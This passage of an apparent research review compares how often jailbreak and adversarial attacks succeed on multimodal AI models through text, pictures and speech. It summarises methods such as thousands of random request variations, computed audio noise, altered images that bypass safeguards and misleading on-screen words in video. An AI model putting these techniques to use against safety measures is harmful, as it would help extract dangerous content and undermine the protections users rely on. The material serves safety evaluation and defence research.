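Two models account for the whole difference. LLaMA-Omni gave harmful answers to 58.9% of spoken requests and 9.6% of written ones, and VITA-1.0 to 41.5% and 12.6%. Without these two, the average would be lower for speech (15.8%) than for text (18.2%). On eight of the other ten models, spoken requests succeeded slightly more often than written ones, by at most about eight requests out of 246.

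Spirit LM and SpeechGPT were the only models that gave harmful answers more often to text than to speech. For Spirit LM, the rates were 56.1% for text and 27.2% for speech. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the two models' poor understanding of speech. A low success rate for spoken attacks may therefore just mean that the model didn't understand the questions.

The researchers also tried four published text attacks in writing and in speech. Two worked better on average in writing and two in speech, and the order could change even on one model. On LLaMA-Omni, one attack never worked in writing but worked 93.1% of the time in speech, while another worked 25.2% of the time in writing and 11.4% in speech. (Chen, Yu and colleagues also found that text attacks often work when read aloud.)

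The highest average success rate in the benchmark, 96.2%, came from AdvWave, which Peng and colleagues class as a sound attack. But the version they tested refines the wording of a request over up to 30 rounds before a speech program reads it out. They didn't test the same reworded requests in writing, so the wording may explain the result more than the sound does. The best text attack, which allowed 40 versions of each request, worked on most models in either form, averaging 86.3% in writing and 90.4% in speech.

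Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-SafetyBench*, deal with poor comprehension by first asking the model to describe each input. They then count only the requests that the model understood:

$$\text{conditional attack success rate} = \frac{\text{harmful answers to understood requests}}{\text{understood requests}}.$$

Suppose a model understands 40 of 100 spoken requests and gives harmful answers to 20 of those 40. Its ordinary attack success rate is 20%, but its conditional rate, which counts only the requests it understood, is 50%. If the same model understands all 100 written requests and gives harmful answers to 30, both rates are 30% for text. Text then looks less safe than speech by the ordinary rate but safer by the conditional rate.

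Pan and colleagues turned 972 harmful requests into 24 forms and tested 11 models. For MiniCPM-o 2.6, the conditional rate was 15.6% for text alone, 49.8% for speech with a written instruction and 62.3% for a picture of words with a written instruction. Ten of the 11 models had a higher average rate with two kinds of input together than with one alone. The average rose from 5.1% to 36.8% for VITA-1.5, but only from 7.3% to 9.3% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

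None of the 11 models was most vulnerable to text alone, and seven were most vulnerable to text, sound and a picture or video together. Chance could explain much of this result, because 12 of the 24 forms combine all three and only one is text alone. If each model's most effective form of attack were random, it would be a three-way combination for five or six of the models.

### Thousands of random variations

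In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) repeated each of 159 harmful requests with small random variations until the model gave a harmful answer or they reached a limit of 10,000 tries in text, or 7,200 in pictures or speech. A language model flagged harmful answers, which the researchers then checked by hand.

After 7,200 tries, the attack success rate on GPT-4o was 87% for text and 56% for pictures. For speech it was 71% or 72% (the paper gives both figures), but the researchers had to use a separate OpenAI service for live conversation, so the speech result isn't strictly for the same system. On Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rate was 59% for speech, about 10 points lower for text and 25% for pictures. Pictures had the lowest rate on both models, while text had the highest on GPT-4o and speech the highest on Gemini. The models date from 2024, and their developers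 have since released several newer generations.

Pictures may have come last because the picture attack was weaker. Each kind of input gets different random variations, and there is no common unit for how much variety they add, so giving two attackers the same number of tries doesn't make them equally strong.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the written requests when asked once without variations, but to 78% within 10,000 tries. Chat models choose their words partly at random, so some of these successes were luck. When sent again, a successful input worked only about 20% of the time.

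Hughes and colleagues describe the effect of more tries with a curve. If $S$ is the share of requests that have succeeded after $N$ tries, then

$$-\log S = a N^{-b}.$$

The left side is zero when every request has succeeded and grows as $S$ falls. The constant $a$ sets the success rate on the first try, and $b$ sets how quickly it rises with more tries. On GPT-4o, text attacks succeeded on 50% of requests within 100 tries and 89% within 10,000. Those two points give $a \approx 4.1$ and $b \approx 0.39$, and the curve predicts about 75% at 1,000 tries.

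The curve shows why researchers must use the same number of tries for each kind of input they compare. Suppose $b$ is 0.3 for both text and pictures, but $a$ is 3 for text and 5 for pictures.

- After one try, text succeeds on 5% of requests and pictures on 0.7%.
- After 100 tries, the rates are 47% and 28%.
- After 10,000 tries, they are 83% and 73%.

The gap grows from 4 points to 19 and then shrinks to 10, although the model has not changed. If $b$ also differed, the curves could cross, and the order could reverse between ten tries and 10,000. Hughes and colleagues found similar values of $b$ for many models but very different values of $a$.

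They also used the curve to predict the final success rates from the first 1,000 tries. The predictions were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points, and were consistently too low where the final rate was high.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, objects that $b$ isn't constant. Some requests are much harder than others, as Yang and colleagues found by repeating questions. The easy requests succeed early, leaving the hard ones for later tries, so the shape of the curve depends on how difficulty varies across requests.

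In Biroli's model, each try at a request succeeds with a probability of about $e^{-E}$, where $E$ is the difficulty of the request and follows a bell curve. The share of requests that still haven't succeeded after $N$ tries is then the average

$$F(N) \approx \left\langle e^{-N e^{-E}} \right\rangle_E.$$

When $S$ is close to 1, this share nearly equals $-\log S$. With a bell curve, extremely hard requests are so rare that $F$ eventually falls faster than any fixed value of $b$ allows, so the effective $b$ rises slowly with more tries. That would help explain why Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low for the most vulnerable models.

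Biroli tested this on five open text models with 3 to 9 billion weights, but not on pictures or speech. Most experiments added random noise to the embeddings instead of varying the text, although Biroli reports that the model's structure also holds for changes to characters. The objection is therefore a reason to distrust forecasts for untried budgets, but it doesn't affect the success rates that Hughes and colleagues measured.

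### Matched scenarios written by people

Random variations don't show what a skilled person can do. In *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), Ford, Van Doren and colleagues at the data company Appen used 363 scenarios written by 26 experienced testers. Each scenario had a text-only version and a version with a picture, both using the same attack strategy. The researchers sent both versions to four models in US English and Mexican Spanish. Nine people rated each of the 5,808 answers, giving 52,272 ratings.

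The attacks succeeded 24.4% of the time with pictures and 26.0% with text alone, and the statistical analysis found no reliable difference between the two across the models as a whole. But in 211 of the 363 picture versions, the harmful part was in the text and the picture was harmless. The test therefore mostly measures the effect of adding a harmless picture, and is weaker evidence about harmful requests contained in the picture itself.

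An earlier study by Van Doren and Ford used the same scenarios in English on the previous generation of models. On GPT-4o, text-only attacks succeeded 30.1% of the time and picture attacks 8.4%. On GPT-5, text-only attacks succeeded 17.7% of the time and picture attacks 18.6%. GPT-5 was less vulnerable to the text attacks and more vulnerable to the picture attacks, so the gap between them nearly disappeared within one generation. Ford and colleagues could reach the models only through the companies' services, so they can't say which change in training or filtering caused this.

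GPT-5 was hardly safer overall than GPT-4o in English. Ford and colleagues report that the attack success rate fell from 19.2% for GPT-4o to 14.7% for GPT-5, but the GPT-5 figure includes the Spanish answers. In English alone, GPT-5's rate was about 18%.

Switching from English to Spanish lowered the attacks' overall success rate across the four models from 27.8% to 22.6%, but the effect varied widely between models. The rate fell from 50.5% to 32.0% on Pixtral Large, from the French company Mistral, and from 18.1% to 11.2% on GPT-5. It stayed at about 11% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Alibaba's Qwen Omni it rose from 31.2% to 35.6%, so in Spanish Qwen Omni replaced Pixtral Large as the most vulnerable of the four.

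Role-play attacks also worked less well in Spanish than in English, while harmful pictures with an innocent or ambiguous caption worked better. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 0.45 times as high in Spanish for role-play and 1.58 times as high for the pictures. If both attacks had succeeded 30% of the time in English, role-play would succeed about 16% of the time in Spanish and the pictures about 40%.

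Ford and colleagues think this happened because developers base safety training mostly on English, which affects how models handle persuasive language more than how they handle pictures. But if training had taught the models to spot role-play in English, role-play should have worked better in Spanish, where they would be worse at spotting it. Translation may have made the wording less persuasive. Ford and colleagues reply that a poor cultural fit would weaken every attack equally, but it could easily weaken attacks that depend on wording more than those that depend on a picture. Different people rated the Spanish answers, and if they were stricter, that could have raised the success rate for harmful pictures.

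Ford and colleagues used an unusually broad scoring rule. Their raters scored answers from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), and any rating above 1 counted as a success. Peng and colleagues also used a five-point scale but counted only answers rated 4 or 5. A mildly harmful answer would count as a success only under Ford and colleagues' rule, so the two sets of percentages aren't comparable.

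The scenario affected the outcome more than the model did. A study that used different scenarios for text and pictures could therefore find a large gap between the two that came only from the scenarios.

### Misleading words in a video

In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) asked models questions about videos and tried to steer them to a chosen wrong answer. They kept that answer fixed and delivered a short, explicit misleading statement in simple wording through the text prompt, speech or words on the screen. A program then checked whether the model gave the chosen answer. The attempts and scoring are therefore more comparable across text, speech and images than in the studies of harmful requests.

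On WorldSense, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos, the most effective form of attack depended on the model. Text was best at getting Qwen2.5-Omni (76.9% of the time) and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (46.6%) to pick the wrong answer the attack was aiming for. On-screen words worked best on Gemini 3.7 Flash (56.7%) and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (49.8%). These models picked that answer 10% to 18% of the time without any attack, so the percentages overstate the attacks' effect.

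The order also depended on the test questions. On MMA-Bench, which asks what a video shows or what can be heard in it, on-screen words worked best on all three Gemini models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The rates for that model were only 1.5% for questions about the picture and 2.6% for questions about the sound, so the change in order is based on very few answers. Speech was never the most effective form on either test, although it often worked better than text on the Gemini models.

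Spoken attacks might succeed more often with a different recording. In a separate run at a lower volume, Chen and Ghadiyaram tried three speech programs on Qwen2.5-Omni, with success rates of 29.0%, 31.0% and 38.8% on MMA-Bench's questions about sound. That range of almost ten points is as large as some of the gaps between speech and on-screen words. Text and on-screen words still succeeded more often on these questions, at 72.3% and 46.2%.

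Text's lead may also matter little in practice, because someone who posts a misleading video controls its sound and pictures but not the question a user types about it. That attacker can use speech or on-screen words, and on-screen words worked better on all four models in both tests.

Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview are the newest models in any of these studies. The newest models tested with harmful requests include Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Later models may not have the same weak points, given the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

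### Wide gaps from unequal attacks

Some studies report that attacks through speech or pictures succeed far more often than attacks through text, usually because they tested no comparable attack on text. *SPIRIT* (2025) found that Qwen2-Audio gave no harmful answers to clean speech, and that the text model inside it gave none to the written questions. Adding random noise made no difference. Noise computed to make the model comply raised the success rate to 79.5%, and a similar attack on LLaMA-Omni reached 91.7%. These results show that a strong sound attack works on these models, but not whether an equally strong text attack would.

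*Beyond Text* (2025), by Kumar, Jena and colleagues at the AI security company Enkrypt AI, reports an even wider gap. Picture attacks on Meta's Llama 4 models succeeded up to 89% of the time for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, while written requests almost always failed. The researchers had altered the pictures to get past safeguards, but the written requests were again plain. On GPT-4o and an open model called GLM-4.5V, success rates for the same kinds of picture attack peaked at 17% to 24%.

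In the study, when a speech program read out the requests in this category unaltered, GPT-4o's audio model gave harmful answers to 25% of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19%. Plain speech almost never worked for most other categories. Whether speech looks like a weak point can therefore depend on the topic of the requests.

Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Now You Hear Me*, matched text and speech more closely by delivering the words of one text attack in five speaking styles. On 520 requests from the standard AdvBench set, speech raised the attack's success rate from 44.4% to 57.9% on OpenAI's live-conversation service and from 86.2% to 88.7% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. On Qwen2.5-Omni, it lowered the rate from 98.9% to 84.6%. Speech shifted each model's rate in the same direction on two other sets of requests.

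The speech figures are for whichever style worked best, which gives speech an advantage. If all five styles were equally effective on Gemini 2.0 Flash, picking the best result would add almost two points by chance alone. That could explain most of the 2.5-point gain on that model, but not the 13.5-point gain on OpenAI's service. Speech did worse on Qwen2.5-Omni despite this advantage, which makes that loss more convincing.

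Even before chat models, picture and text attacks on the same model differed in how often they succeeded. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions*, Evtimov, Howes and colleagues (2020) attacked classifiers that decide whether a meme is hateful from its picture and caption. On average, picture attacks flipped 45% of the answers that had been correct and text attacks flipped 30%, even though the classifiers relied heavily on the caption. Attacking both at once flipped up to 73%.

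The gap between pictures and text depended on what the attacker knew. An attacker with the classifier's weights could flip 98% of correct answers on some classifiers by altering the picture with projected gradient descent, compared with 25% to 30% by changing characters in the text. An attacker without access to the classifier or its training data could still flip 12% to 17% by altering the picture. Light random changes to the text flipped 9% to 15%, and heavy ones 25% to 30%. So without access, text was about as easy to attack as pictures when the text changes were light, and easier when they were heavy. The heavy changes may have made some captions hard for people to read, which would make those successes less meaningful.

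### The results side by side

The percentages in this table are attack success rates, and only figures in the same row can be compared. A dash means the comparison didn't include that kind of input.

| Study | Model | Text | Pictures | Speech | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | GPT-4o | 87% | 56% | 71–72% | Separate service for speech |
| Hughes and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro | about 49% | 25% | 59% | Different random variations |
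| Ford and colleagues, English | GPT-4o | 30.1% | 8.4% | – | Most pictures only accompany harmful text |
| Ford and colleagues, English | GPT-5 | 17.7% | 18.6% | – | Same |
| Ford and colleagues, English | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6% | 10.9% | – | Same |
| Ford and colleagues, English | Pixtral Large | 55.4% | 45.5% | – | Same |
| Ford and colleagues, English | Qwen Omni | 30.5% | 31.9% | – | Same |
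| Peng and colleagues | Average of 12 models | 17.0% | – | 21.5% | Some models understand speech poorly |
| Peng and colleagues | LLaMA-Omni | 9.6% | – | 58.9% | No attack in either form |
| Peng and colleagues | Spirit LM | 56.1% | – | 27.2% | Poor understanding of speech |
| Pan and colleagues | MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 15.6% | 62.3% | 49.8% | Written instruction added to pictures and speech |
| Chen and Ghadiyaram, WorldSense | Qwen2.5-Omni | 76.9% | 73.2% | 60.6% | Loudness and visibility have no common unit |
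| Chen and Ghadiyaram, WorldSense | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36.6% | 49.8% | 48.3% | Same |
| Chen and Ghadiyaram, WorldSense | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 53.8% | 56.7% | 43.4% | Same |
| Chen and Ghadiyaram, WorldSense | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.6% | 41.0% | 32.2% | Same |
| Yu and colleagues, AdvBench | GPT-4o live service | 44.4% | – | 57.9% | Best of five speaking styles |
| Yu and colleagues, AdvBench | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 86.2% | – | 88.7% | Same |
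| Yu and colleagues, AdvBench | Qwen2.5-Omni | 98.9% | – | 84.6% | Same |
| *SPIRIT* | Qwen2-Audio | 0% | – | 79.5% | No attack on text |
| Kumar and colleagues | Llama 4 | near 0% | up to 89% | – | No attack on text |
| Evtimov and colleagues | Hateful-meme classifiers | 30% | 45% | – | Gradient attack on pictures, character changes in text |

Enough studies include GPT-4o to check whether text, picture and speech attacks rank in the same order each time. Text attacks succeeded more often than picture attacks in both tests that made a serious attempt at each, one using random variations and the other using scenarios written by people. Picture attacks did better only in Kumar and colleagues' study, where the text was plain. The results for speech conflict. Text did better than speech when Hughes and colleagues used a separate service for each, but speech did better when Yu and colleagues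 used one service for both.

On Qwen2.5-Omni, attacks through text worked better than attacks through speech, both for harmful requests and for misleading statements about videos. A model may therefore have an input type that is fairly consistently easier to attack, and that type may differ between models. But LLaMA-Omni is a clear exception, since whether text or speech worked better changed when Peng and colleagues changed only the attack.

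## Why a weakness in one kind of input carries over to another

Text attacks often still work when a speech program reads them aloud, because some chat models turn spoken and written words into nearly the same internal vectors. Refusals can carry over for the same reason. But when the vectors for a picture or a recording are far from those for the equivalent text, a model may answer a harmful request that it would refuse if the request were written. Bringing the vectors closer together makes the model's safety more similar across types of input, which helps only if the model resists text attacks.

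### Transcribing speech or mapping it into the same space

A voice assistant can be a pipeline in which a speech recogniser transcribes the audio and passes only the transcript to a text model. If the recogniser transcribes a spoken jailbreak correctly, the text model is exactly as likely to give a harmful answer as if someone had typed the jailbreak.

An omni-model processes speech without first transcribing it. Chen and colleagues describe the usual design in *The Alignment Curse*, using Qwen2.5-Omni as an example. An audio encoder turns the recording into vectors of the same length as text embeddings, and one language model processes both. Developers typically start by training the encoder while keeping the language model fixed, so the encoder must learn to produce vectors that a text model can already use. They then train the two together.

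Some models that take sound directly still behave much like pipelines. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) compared such models with pipelines that used Whisper and the same language model. One of them, Ultravox, nearly always agreed with its pipeline about the topic of a news story, scoring 0.93 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its pipeline, scoring between 0.54 and 0.85 on three tasks that depend only on the words. Billa also found words from the transcript in the models' internal vectors, and evidence that the models needed this information to do the tasks.

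Billa didn't test any attacks, but a model that makes the same ordinary mistakes as a pipeline probably also shares many of its text model's weaknesses. The contrast with Qwen2-Audio suggests that some models share more of these weaknesses than others.

### From similar vectors to similar answers

Chen and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this. Imagine typing many requests into a model, then speaking the same requests, and recording the vector $z$ that the model computes for each one. This gives two distributions of vectors, $P_{\text{text}}$ and $P_{\text{audio}}$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart they are. For each spoken request, we ask how many times more likely its vector is under the speech distribution than under the text one, take the logarithm, and average the results:

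$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{audio}} \,\|\, P_{\text{text}}) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_{\text{audio}}}\left[\log \frac{P_{\text{audio}}(z)}{P_{\text{text}}(z)}\right].$$

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same, and it has no upper limit. Suppose the vectors fall into two groups, A and B. Typed requests land in each group half the time, while spoken requests land in A 60% of the time and in B 40%. The divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.02.

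The argument has three steps:

1. Once the model has computed $z$, the chance of an unsafe answer depends only on $z$, whether the request was typed or spoken. The overall chance for each kind of input is the average over its distribution.
2. A chance lies between 0 and 1, so the two averages can't differ by more than the largest difference in probability that the distributions give to any set of vectors. In the example, that difference is 0.1. The averages differ by this much if every vector in A leads to an unsafe answer and no vector in B does.
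3. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality says that this largest difference is at most the square root of half the divergence.

So if the divergence is at most $d$,

$$\left|\Pr(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{audio}) - \Pr(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{text})\right| \le \sqrt{d/2}.$$

With a divergence of 0.02, the limit is 0.10, almost exactly the largest difference possible in the example. For a pipeline that transcribes perfectly, $d$ is zero and the two chances are equal. When $d$ is 2 or more, the limit is at least 1 and therefore uninformative, since two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

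The first step is the most questionable because a language model can use the vectors for every part of the input as it generates its answer. The limit therefore holds only if $z$ includes everything that affects the answer.

### Reading text attacks aloud

Chen and colleagues tried three published text attacks on 100 harmful requests, testing each attack first as typed text and then read aloud by a speech program. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how specifically and convincingly it complied. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, they also estimated the divergence between the typed and spoken versions of each attack.

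| Text attack | Estimated divergence | Largest difference allowed | Score, typed | Score, spoken | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| ReNeLLM | 3.33 | 1.29 (no real limit) | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.26 |

The first two drops fall within their limits, and the third limit is too loose to rule out any drop. These results illustrate the argument but don't prove that it explains the model's behaviour. One reason is that the inequality applies to the probability of an unsafe answer, and the score isn't a probability. This may not matter much, because the same proof would work for an average score between 0 and 1 if the score depended only on the answer.

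A more serious problem is that the divergence is an estimate. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell spoken vectors from typed ones, and calculated the divergence from the odds it gave. A divergence of 3.33 means that the classifier typically gave odds of about 28 to 1 that a spoken vector came from speech. They had first compressed each vector to 15 numbers. Compression can only remove differences, so the divergence between the full vectors may be larger than the estimate, and the true limit may be looser.

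The divergence is also a poor predictor of the size of the drop. AutoDAN-Turbo and ReNeLLM had almost the same drop, although their divergences differ by a factor of 15.

Chen and colleagues ran the same attacks on four other models. One of these, InteractiveOmni, was a clear exception to the general pattern.

| Request | Five-model average, typed | Five-model average, spoken | InteractiveOmni, typed | InteractiveOmni, spoken |
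|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| PAP | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Without InteractiveOmni, PAP's average would fall only from about 0.82 to 0.78 when spoken. But three of the other four models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so the averages may not hold for omni-models in general.

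The spoken attacks scored lower mostly because the answers were less harmful. The models still rarely refused. On average, 94% of the answers to each spoken attack contained no stock refusal phrase, compared with 97% to 99% for the typed versions.

On InteractiveOmni, the estimated divergence was above 3 for all three attacks, so the inequality allows a drop of any size. That doesn't mean the model's speech input is safe, because two other attacks, which combined sound with written instructions, scored 0.63 and 0.69 on the model.

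The ReNeLLM attack relies on written formatting that speech programs tend to drop or garble, but reading it aloud reduced its effectiveness by only 0.14 on Qwen3-Omni and 0.11 on GPT-4o's audio model, compared with 0.26 to 0.47 on the others. Those two were the newest and most capable models in the test. The "curse" in the paper's title is that a model that understands speech better may also pick up more of the weaknesses of its text input.

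### When refusals carry over

If a model resists harmful requests in text, the same inequality limits how much less safe it can be when those requests are spoken. If a model answers 2% of typed requests unsafely and the divergence is 0.02, it answers at most 12% of the spoken versions unsafely. The low scores for requests without an attack fit this pattern. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker could still alter the sound to move its vectors away from those for text.

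*VoxSafeBench* shows that one safeguard can carry over from text to speech while another fails in the same model. Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5% of harmful requests typed in English and 92.1% of the same requests in clear speech. But when researchers asked it to repeat, format or save credentials such as account numbers, it disclosed them in response to 23.9% of typed requests and 77.7% of spoken ones. A single measure of how similarly the model represents speech and text couldn't predict both results.

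Some requests are risky only because of information in the sound, so a model would not refuse the same words in text and has no refusal to carry over to speech. GPT-4o's audio model gave a direct answer every time a child's voice asked for something suitable only for an adult, such as how to use a power drill. Given a written note that the speaker was a child, the safest of three text models responded appropriately to 92.5% of the requests.

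### When safety training covers text better

Models are often less likely to refuse a harmful request when it includes a picture. *MMAligner* (2026) reports that the average refusal rate of four open models fell by 31.61% when equivalent requests included pictures. The rates for two of them, LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT, fell below 5%. The paper concludes that the models had understood the requests and that the drop came from a failure of the safety mechanism, not from the pictures making the harmful intent harder to recognise.

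Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* that the model has learned to refuse, but pictures and sound shift its internal vectors to a region where that training works less well. In their view, the common explanation that developers include too few harmful pictures and recordings in safety training covers only part of the problem.

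To test this, they calculated two directions in a model's vector space. The refusal direction runs from the average vector for harmful text the model answered to the average for harmful text it refused. The drift direction runs from the average vector for text to the average for the same requests in other forms, excluding any movement along the refusal direction. The further inputs had drifted, the more the vectors for refused and answered requests overlapped, and the more often harmful requests succeeded.

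The researchers then subtracted some of the drift while the model was running:

$$h' = h - \lambda g.$$

Here $h$ is the model's vector, $g$ is the drift direction and $\lambda$ sets how much to subtract. Because $g$ is perpendicular to the refusal direction, subtracting it doesn't itself push the vector towards refusal. Attack success rates still generally fell, which is better evidence that drift is a cause than the correlation alone. Subtracting too much made the models worse at ordinary tasks.

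Without any correction, the three models in the main test had these attack success rates:

| Model | Pictures | Video | Sound | Text and sound | Omni-modal inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 82.1% | 65.6% | 56.6% | 48.8% | 43.0% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 86.4% | 72.6% | 57.6% | 35.2% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 83.8% | 74.4% | 20.8% | 22.4% | 12.6% |

Attacks on all three models succeeded most often through pictures. The full method, ReGap, which adjusts the correction to each input, lowered the success rates to between 17.1% and 48.5% for pictures and between 8.8% and 14.2% for sound. But on a second test, which combined pictures with text, it lowered MiniCPM-o 4.5's rate just from 69.8% to 65.4%. Correcting drift therefore removes only part of the weakness.

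A lack of training examples also seems to matter. Further training on VLGuard, a set of safety examples with pictures, cut Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's rate for pictures from 82.1% to 34.1%. Its rate for sound also fell, from 56.6% to 37.4%, but its rate for video rose from 65.6% to 72.8%. Safety training on one kind of input can therefore help with another, but it doesn't always.

Drift isn't always large enough to weaken refusals. Wang and colleagues presented the same words to Qwen2.5-Omni-7B as text, pictures, speech and video, and calculated a separate refusal direction for each form. They compared each direction with the one for text, using cosine similarity and the ratio of their lengths.

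| Input | Cosine with text | Length relative to text |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 0.974 | 1.007 |
| Picture of the words | 0.941 | 0.948 |
| Video of the words | 0.896 | 0.853 |
| Request divided between inputs | 0.73–0.86 | 0.45–0.72 |

Multiplying the two figures gives the strength of the refusal signal along the text direction. It is about 98% of the text signal for speech, 89% for pictures and 76% for video, but between 33% and 62% for divided requests. The model also refused divided requests less often than the others, which fits their weaker signal.

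Guo and colleagues found the reverse, that requests combining different kinds of input succeeded less often than pictures alone. The two studies used different models and test sets, so neither shows whether combining inputs makes a model more or less safe in general.

The studies agree more closely that the refusal direction is largely the same across different kinds of input. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) found that strengthening refusal directions learned from text alone made models safer with pictures and video. But without an adjustment for the shift between kinds of input, the models also refused too many harmless requests.

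### Whether a combined model is as weak as its weakest input

A model that combines a picture and a recording gives an attacker two inputs to alter, though it might also be harder to fool, because either input can make up for damage to the other. Nakano, Zuzak and colleagues conclude in *Trustworthy and Robust Machine Learning for Multimedia*, from tests on small networks, that combined models are "only as robust as their most susceptible modality".

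The networks identified a digit from a handwritten image, a spoken recording or both. Those that combined the two inputs did better than a network that used only one when the attacker could alter only that input, but worse than the image-only network when the attacker could alter both.

For example, suppose a network adds up the evidence from the image and the recording. Each gives 3 points for the right digit, and a negative total means a wrong answer. An attacker can remove 2 points from the image and 4.5 from the recording.

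| Network | Input attacked | Points left |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | Image | 1 |
| Sound only | Sound | −1.5 |
| Combined | Image | 4 |
| Combined | Sound | 1.5 |
| Combined | Both | −0.5 |

The combined network fails only when the attacker alters both inputs, and even then it does better than the sound-only network. Nakano and colleagues found the same pattern. Their sound-only network fell to about 60% accuracy at the smallest limit they tested, while the combined networks stayed above 60% under attacks on both inputs until the limit was four times as large. Their conclusion is too strong, because the combined networks were less robust than the image network but more robust than the sound network.

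It is also unclear whether sound was the weaker input, because the researchers used the same numerical limit for pixel values and for a summary of the frequencies in each recording, and the two aren't comparable.

The way a model combines its inputs may create an additional weakness. Vishwamitra, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Measuring Robustness of Multimodal Learning*, attacked models that take images and text by removing the parts of the input that link the two. In the worst case, the attack succeeded every time after removing 1.16% of the input. They conclude that testing these models with attacks on only one kind of input makes them look more robust than they are. But in their preliminary test, projected gradient descent on the image alone also succeeded almost every time, changing far more of the image but only slightly at each point. Removing the part of a picture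 that a question is about could also leave a person unable to answer, so some of the removal attack's successes may not count as adversarial examples.

In *SOUNDBREAK*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) attacked newer models that take sound, video and text. They tested whether changing only the sound could change the models' answers about a video. They used the models' weights to compute one sound, which they added to every recording. On VideoLLaMA2, the strongest version of the attack changed 96% of the answers that had been correct. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell from 95.6% to 3.9%, well below what guessing would normally achieve, so the attack did more than make the sound useless.

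The sound added in that attack had about twice the amplitude of the original recording, so people would easily hear it. A quieter version, with slightly less amplitude than the recording, succeeded 56% of the time, but people would easily hear that too.

The same study reports that a weaker version of the attack succeeded 5.1% of the time on Qwen2.5-Omni and 4.4% on Qwen3-Omni, compared with 10.3% on VideoLLaMA2. The Qwen models may be harder to attack, since a stronger version that targets the audio encoder also changed their encoders' outputs less than it changed VideoLLaMA2's.

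Attacks through two inputs can reinforce each other when they have the same goal. When Chen and Ghadiyaram put the same misleading statement into a video's speech and on-screen words, Qwen2.5-Omni gave the intended wrong answer to 83% of questions about the picture and 83% of questions about the sound. Both rates were higher than with misleading speech or on-screen words alone.

When the speech and the on-screen words pushed towards different wrong answers, the model chose the answer in the speech only about 21% of the time. Its accuracy on questions about the picture still fell by 56 percentage points, compared with 60 when the two messages agreed. Conflicting messages made it much harder to force a particular wrong answer, but they were almost as effective for an attacker who would accept any wrong answer.
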